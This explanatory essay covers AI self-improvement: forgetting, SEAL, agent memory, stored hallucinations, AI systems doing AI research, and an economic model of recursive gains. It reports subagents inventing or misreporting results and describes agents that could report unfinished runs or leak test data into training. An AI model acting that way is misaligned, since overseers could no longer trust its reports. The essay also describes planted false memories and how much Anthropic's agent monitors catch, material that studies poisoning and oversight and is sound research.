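A model with a single weight shows how forgetting happens. Suppose it predicts a flat's monthly rent by multiplying the floor area by that weight. In one town the rent is $10 per square metre, so training sets the weight to 10. If the developer then trains the model only on a town where the rent is $20, the weight moves to 20 and the predictions for the first town become twice the actual rent. The new data includes no flats from the first town, so training doesn't correct this error. A large network has billions of weights and usually forgets only part of what it learned,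 but it stores many facts and skills in the same weights, so changing them to improve one can damage others.

Mixing old examples into the new training data reduces forgetting, for much the same reason that keeping human data reduces collapse. But it requires storing the old examples and using more compute to train on them again.

### A model that writes its own training material

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, is a method for updating a model's weights with material that the model writes itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested it on short reading passages:

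1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it, which they call a self-edit.
2. A training program updates the weights using this material.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The lists that led to the best answers become examples from which the model learns to write better lists.

The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, answered correctly after different kinds of training. In the last column, it learned 200 passages in one run.

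| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own list, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, while training on its own lists of restatements helped a good deal. After two rounds of practice, it learned slightly more from its own lists than from those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This goes a little beyond weak self-improvement, because the model became better at producing its own training material.

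Every passage came with reference answers, so SEAL relies on an external check, and that check is incomplete. If a list contains a false statement that none of the questions covers, the model can still earn a high score, and training will store the false statement along with the rest.

To measure forgetting, Zweiger and colleagues fed the model one passage after another and retested it on all the earlier ones after each update. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. They included no protection against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that tests each proposed update for forgetting and rejects it or scales it down if it causes too much.

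The method is also slow. Testing one list takes 30 to 45 seconds because the model has to be trained and examined each time. Two rounds with 50 passages and five lists per passage would take between four and just over six hours if the tests were run one after another.

### Temporary changes to the weights

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for one task and then discards the changes. Zweiger and colleagues tried this on a small set of ARC puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The model, Llama-3.2-1B, chose how to make extra practice examples, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and how fast to learn from them.

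Without any weight changes, the model solved none of the test puzzles. When it chose its own training settings, it succeeded in 20% of attempts, or 72.5% after SEAL had trained it to choose better ones. There were only eight test puzzles with five attempts each, so 72.5% is 29 out of 40. With settings designed by people, the model solved all eight, but Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that could be solved this way.

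Temporary changes cannot build up, so a mistake in one puzzle does not affect the next, and the model forgets nothing permanently. However, it also loses what it learned from each puzzle. Test-time training therefore lets a model adapt quickly, but it becomes continual learning only if the model keeps some of the changes.

### Written memory

A system can also learn with its weights frozen, by taking notes that the model reads before it starts a new task. Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, observes that most agents store what they learn this way. Products already use a related kind of stored guidance, and Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, cite Anthropic's Agent Skills as an example.

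Zou gave an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation, each about 100,000 words long. Every night the agent rewrote its notes within a size limit. At the end it correctly answered 76% of questions about what users had said, compared with 14% for a version that kept only the most recent conversation. It recalled older facts no worse than newer ones. Adding a note does not overwrite the others, so written memory largely avoids catastrophic forgetting until space runs out. But ten days is a short test, and the size limit never caused a whole note to be removed.

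Notes can improve an agent's performance as well as its recall. Wang and colleagues tested agents on text simulations of household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged across three models, a standard agent that carried nothing over between tasks succeeded in about 41% of them, while one that could look up records of its earlier attempts succeeded in 53.5%. This was a lasting improvement in the system, made without changing the models' weights.

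### How a stored hallucination differs from a single false reply

If a shop's chatbot invents a returns address, one customer sends a parcel to the wrong place, but the next may still get the right address. If the chatbot saves the invented address to its memory, every later customer may get it. The chatbot will also treat the saved address as evidence, so it may only confirm the mistake when asked to check its answer.

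A note can look more reliable than the remark it came from. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) shows how a program that extracts facts from conversations can turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement. In its example, an agent relied on the statement and gave someone access they should not have had. The original remark was no longer available, so the agent could not see how weak the evidence was.

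The number of stored errors depends on both how often the system makes them and how quickly it removes them. Suppose an agent writes 20 notes a day and 1% of them are false. After a year it will have about 73 false notes if nothing removes them. If a daily check removes 10% of the false notes in memory, the number will level off at about two. An agent can therefore keep learning while it hallucinates if something corrects its memory. But a check that rejects too much will also delete true notes, which is why *KEEPER* (2026) measures both how long errors persist and how well valid facts are retained.

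#### False notes in memory

Zou tested the effect of false notes by altering conversations before the agent summarised them. Changing details in 40% of the messages to plausible but wrong ones lowered recall from 76% to 60%. Disrupting the same share with text from *Moby-Dick* had no effect on average, because the agent noticed the strange text and left it out.

When Zou planted plausible but wrong details in some of the messages containing an answer and at least one stayed intact, the agent answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% with no alterations. He used one model and three sets of conversations. The agent's own hallucinations might be at least as hard for it to detect as the planted errors, since they come from what it already treats as plausible.

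*MemDoctor* (2026) tracked planted errors through the memory of an agent that handles images and text. By the end of a conversation, 80% of the distorted records remained. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and the agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers.

False notes can also reappear after someone deletes them. Suppose a household robot's memory contains the rule "mugs are always in the cupboard". The robot looks only in cupboards, so its records show it finding mugs only there. If an engineer deletes the rule and the robot then draws new lessons from its records, it may write the same rule again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with this explanation but do not prove that the old rules caused the new ones.

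#### Repairing a memory

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep records of what happened but not the conclusions drawn from them. Their agent uses past records to work out advice for each task, then discards the advice after using it once. It succeeded in 59.9% of tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for an agent that relied on stored rules and summaries. When the same system was tested with and without storing its advice, discarding it worked better in all four cases. The largest difference was on household tasks with Llama-4-Scout, which succeeded 54.7% of the time when the advice was discarded and 26.7% when it was stored. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were 96.0% and 92.7%.

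Other methods try to find the bad entries. *MemDoctor*'s agent relied on outside feedback to learn that an answer was wrong. Given up to five rounds, it then traced the failure to the right stage of its memory process in 67% of cases and recovered the correct answer in 62%. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes a method that needs less outside help. The agent weakly reactivates its memories to expose those that an attacker has planted, then selectively forgets them. *Manufactured Confidence* recommends never basing an important decision on a single memory, because only a second source can show whether a confident note is true.

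#### False facts in the weights

A false belief in a model's weights is harder to repair than one in a note, which can be deleted. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that a model can acquire such beliefs even when its answers are checked against an answer key. They illustrate this with a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" but along the way suggests that the mountain is in Arizona, then retracts this. Because the answer is right, training rewards everything the model wrote, including the part about Arizona.

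Researchers trained six models on general-knowledge questions and questions about stories, and used GPT-4.1-mini to find false statements in reasoning that led to right answers. They then turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and tracked how often the models chose it. After training had rewarded a false statement, the models chose it 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false statements the models made about questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points.

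On the general-knowledge questions, models memorised the false statements they had retracted about as strongly as the ones they had not. The effect was larger on harder questions, probably because this kind of training gives more weight to a right answer when right answers are rare. The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When the correct option was "none of the above", they chose it 7.23 points less often than before.

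Neither a second pass through the training questions nor a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour erased the false facts. The penalty reduced the effect by only about half a point. Checking every statement in the reasoning might work better, but it would take a lot of resources and could discourage models from exploring ideas they later reject.

A multiple-choice test does not show how often a model would repeat a falsehood in conversation. Since "none of the above" was a correct choice, the true answer was presumably not among the other options, so the test mostly measures which falsehood a model is most likely to choose. But the probability that the models assigned to the false statements themselves also rose sharply after training rewarded those statements. Over two passes, the models' scores on new questions improved by 3.2% on average for general knowledge and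 8.9% for the stories, so the models were storing false facts while becoming more accurate overall.

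## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies now use their models to write training code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, so a model's false beliefs could also end up in the design of its successor. This is the widest self-improvement loop, since it includes a company's models, software and staff, and it resembles Drexler's network of services more than a single program rewriting itself. It is also a good test of the sceptics' argument, because if systems that hallucinate cannot improve themselves in a lasting way, today's models should contribute little to their successors.

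### What the developers report

Most figures on this subject come from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is a share of lines, so it is weak evidence of how useful the code is. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

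Anthropic also gives each new model the same engineering task, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, so Anthropic cannot train its real models 52 times faster. But the results can still be compared to show progress between models, and, as with AlphaEvolve, a false claim about a speedup does not raise a model's score.

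Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take an unhelpful detour. Models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's choices were evenly divided between the two kinds, it would prefer the model's suggestion roughly 42% of the time, which would make the model useful as an adviser but not yet able to replace the researcher.

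#### The share of research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is level 4 on a 0-to-5 scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At this level, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5, where no person takes part.

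The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The automation scale describes how people and Claude divide the work, and a higher level does not necessarily mean better results or faster progress.

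#### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now has, by its own measurements, an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full agent-workday to the total.

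Other figures from OpenAI show how much the agents still rely on people. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months involved at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents do not account for the whole increase.

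#### How far to trust the figures

Staff surveys are probably the weakest of this evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that an employee survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR's criticism does not only favour the sceptics, since it also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

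The companies also benefit from reporting impressive numbers. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's June essay along with many sincere beliefs. Still, the speedup task has an external check, and both companies published results that show their models' limits. Together, the figures make it hard to argue that hallucinating models contribute nothing to their successors, but they give only a rough idea of how large the contribution is.

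### Two research projects that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that no program can score. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

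They used the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike the expected examples. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web.

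The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the experts gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The experts found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' initial ideas resembled their own, but the experiments were poorly chosen and the conclusions didn't follow from them.

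The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

#### What the agents did with criticism

The agents could send drafts to another copy of the model, which reviewed them as a conference referee would. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the weaknesses the experts later found. But it listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that recommendation too much weight.

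Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. They cannot confirm this because both papers the AI reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

#### The role of hallucination

The experts' main complaints were about poor judgement: the agents reported real results but drew the wrong lessons from them. Hallucination did not cause the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent, invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft. Other cases may have gone unnoticed.

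This supports the sceptics' first premise, since open-ended research does seem to need good judgement of one's own work. It weakens the rest of their argument, because a system that catches its false statements can still lack that judgement. Eliminating hallucination might therefore not help much.

#### How much the result can bear

The study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers who led it are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of the project on tables, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same failures, so the choice of model and software probably does not explain them. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and newer models may do better.

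A project described in Anthropic's June essay seems to support the opposite conclusion. Claude agents looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. On a scale where 0% is the weak model's own performance and 100% is that of the strong model trained on correct answers, two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the weak model scored 60 on a test and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, these results would correspond to scores of about 65 and 79.

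Anthropic calls the weak supervision project open-ended because the agents designed every experiment. Kirgis and colleagues list what appears to be the same project among those with automatic scoring. Both descriptions are reasonable, but the scoring probably explains much of the difference in results between these agents and the ones writing conference papers. The weak supervision agents could see whether an idea had raised the score, while the others had to decide for themselves what would count as success.

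How much this limits self-improvement depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can speed up much of the work without good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than improving a well-defined score.

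### How a false result could reach the next model

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out whether removing repeated passages from a model's training text makes the model more accurate. The agent might support the idea with a paper that doesn't exist. The false citation could lead to a wasted experiment, but it would not change the result, because the experiment directly measures how removing the passages affects accuracy.

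The code is a more serious risk. If it calls an invented function, it will crash, and the agent will find out within seconds. A more dangerous bug would let some of the test questions into the training text. The program would run normally, and the model's score would rise only because it had been trained on the answers. A unit test would catch this only if somebody had written it to check for that overlap.

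The result could also be luck. If the new model gets 71% of 1,000 questions right and the old one gets 70%, chance could easily explain the difference. Researchers usually address this by training each version several times from different random starting points and testing on more questions. Training each version five times would take ten runs instead of two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs, so repetition on this scale can be a major expense.

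The agent might also report a score from a run that never finished. Another agent can easily catch this by comparing the report with the original log, much as the main agents did in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Checking an interpretation is harder. In the project on tables, a replication briefly seemed to reverse the main finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

A correct result on a small model may still fail on a large one. Anthropic's work on weak supervision, for example, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Only a large training run can show whether a result holds at scale, and this is usually the slowest and most expensive check. It is also the check that an agent's false claim is least likely to pass, because a change that doesn't help will not improve the larger model. But when engineers combine many changes in one run, they may not be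 able to tell which of them helped.

#### Human review

A person may review the change before it becomes part of the next model. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code so quickly. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays amount to about 25 hours of agent activity for each researcher's workday. If checking an hour of that activity took ten minutes, each researcher would spend about four hours a day checking.

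Automated review can relieve some of this pressure. Anthropic estimates that its Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website and missed the rest. Replication by a different model, or by people who did not write the code, gives better protection but requires more resources.

Anthropic monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour. One system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of those reach a person, according to Mint. These systems may therefore not flag an agent that honestly draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

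A false result is therefore most likely to go undetected when it looks plausible, improves the score and would cost a lot to replicate. It could lead to a useless change in the next model or give that model a hidden weakness. This would not necessarily stop self-improvement, because the company can still measure whether the new model is better overall and find the fault later.

#### Co-improvement

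Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that developers should keep people in this process. They propose "co-improvement", which means building AI systems that are good at doing research with people, from the first ideas to the experiments. They expect this to be faster and safer than pursuing fully autonomous self-improvement.

The evidence on current agents fits the co-improvement proposal quite well. The agents are fast at coding and experiments but weak at deciding when to abandon an approach, and an experienced researcher could save them days of work by helping with that decision. But human attention is already scarce, so co-improvement would work best if people spent their time on the few decisions that matter most, which someone would first have to identify.

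### Whether the gains sustain themselves

Better models could help build still better ones, but each round of gains might be smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

- *r* is the return to research: the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Research effort combines people, experiments and AI researchers.
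- *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable a model is.
- *c* is the number of points a model gains from a proportional increase in efficiency, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1. They put *c* at about 6.5. The condition then holds if *e* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

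So far, every tripling of efficiency has taken a tripling of research effort. That efficiency gain also adds about 7 points to a model's score (6.5 × ln 3). The loop sustains itself only if those 7 points make the model useful enough to triple research effort again without more people or chips. Based on reported gains in engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point adds only about 9% to research effort, so 7 points would not quite double it. AI would still speed up research, but progress would slow if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

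#### How uncertain the estimate is

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and its result depends heavily on its inputs. They also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other values unchanged, this would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the current 9%. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. This is possible, since OpenAI reported that the share of research computing it used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

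The 9% figure relies on reported productivity gains, so it has the usual problems of self-measurement. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, reported no sustained twofold acceleration. This is compatible with staff feeling several times more productive. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half of it spent writing code and half choosing experiments and checking results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes five and a half weeks. Even if the coding took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

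The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses "lossy self-improvement" to describe a loop in which models help build their successors but friction reduces the gain. Cunningham and colleagues' model includes several sources of friction, such as shortages of computing power, data or human judgement. It also allows for "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if software already runs at 50% of its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double that speed.

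These limits are evidence against an imminent explosion, but not against self-improvement in general. A loop with a strength of roughly 0.6, as the 9% figure implies, still makes the next model better than it would otherwise be.

### Whether these models are already near-AGI

Sceptics could reply, as they could about AlphaEvolve's use of Gemini, that these models are already close to AGI. This reply is logically sound, but sceptics who make it again give up the conclusion that self-improvement is still far off. To keep that conclusion, they would have to say that today's models are not near-AGI, and then the models' contribution counts against the claim that self-improvement requires near-general intelligence.

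A sceptic might instead deny that this is *self*-improvement, because people choose the goals and often step in. Yang and colleagues' definition requires the loop to run without continuing human correction, so most of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic probably does not meet it. The claim would then apply only to fully autonomous research, which no company says it has achieved.

Researchers disagree about whether current models are AGI. Unlike Agüera y Arcas, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, says not even OpenAI's Astra is AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC puzzles, defines AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. By that definition, a model could excel at AI research and still not be AGI because it learns unfamiliar tasks too slowly.

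Some of the evidence Kirgis and colleagues cite suggests that current models do fall short in this way. Researchers at Epoch AI had several leading models play a complex board game 30 times and gave them a place to write down what they had learned, but the models did not improve. Language models also still get some trick questions wrong, even though they do very well on much more technical tests. Because their abilities are broad but uneven, people may disagree about whether to call them near-AGI, depending on whether they look at the range of tasks the models can attempt or at the gaps.

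#### Which abilities the loop uses

Whether a system counts as near-general matters less if researchers can identify which abilities self-improvement depends on. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency depends only on the narrow ones. A system could therefore keep getting better at AI research without improving as much at law or medicine.

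This is a feature of their model rather than an experimental finding, and they describe the sharp division as a simplification. AI research may draw on abilities that look general, such as recognising when a whole approach has failed. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study lacked this ability, and training on easily scored tasks may not teach it. But an ability can be hard to acquire without being general. For example, a researcher who is excellent at judging experiments may be poor at judging investments or people.

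The companies' models are both broad and good at AI research, so their results cannot show whether self-improvement requires breadth. A better test would compare a broad model with one trained mainly on code and AI research, giving both the same tools and budget. If the specialised model contributed as much to its successor, generality would not be the reason for the gains. FunSearch is not such a test, because its main model was a general-purpose language model that Google had trained further on code.
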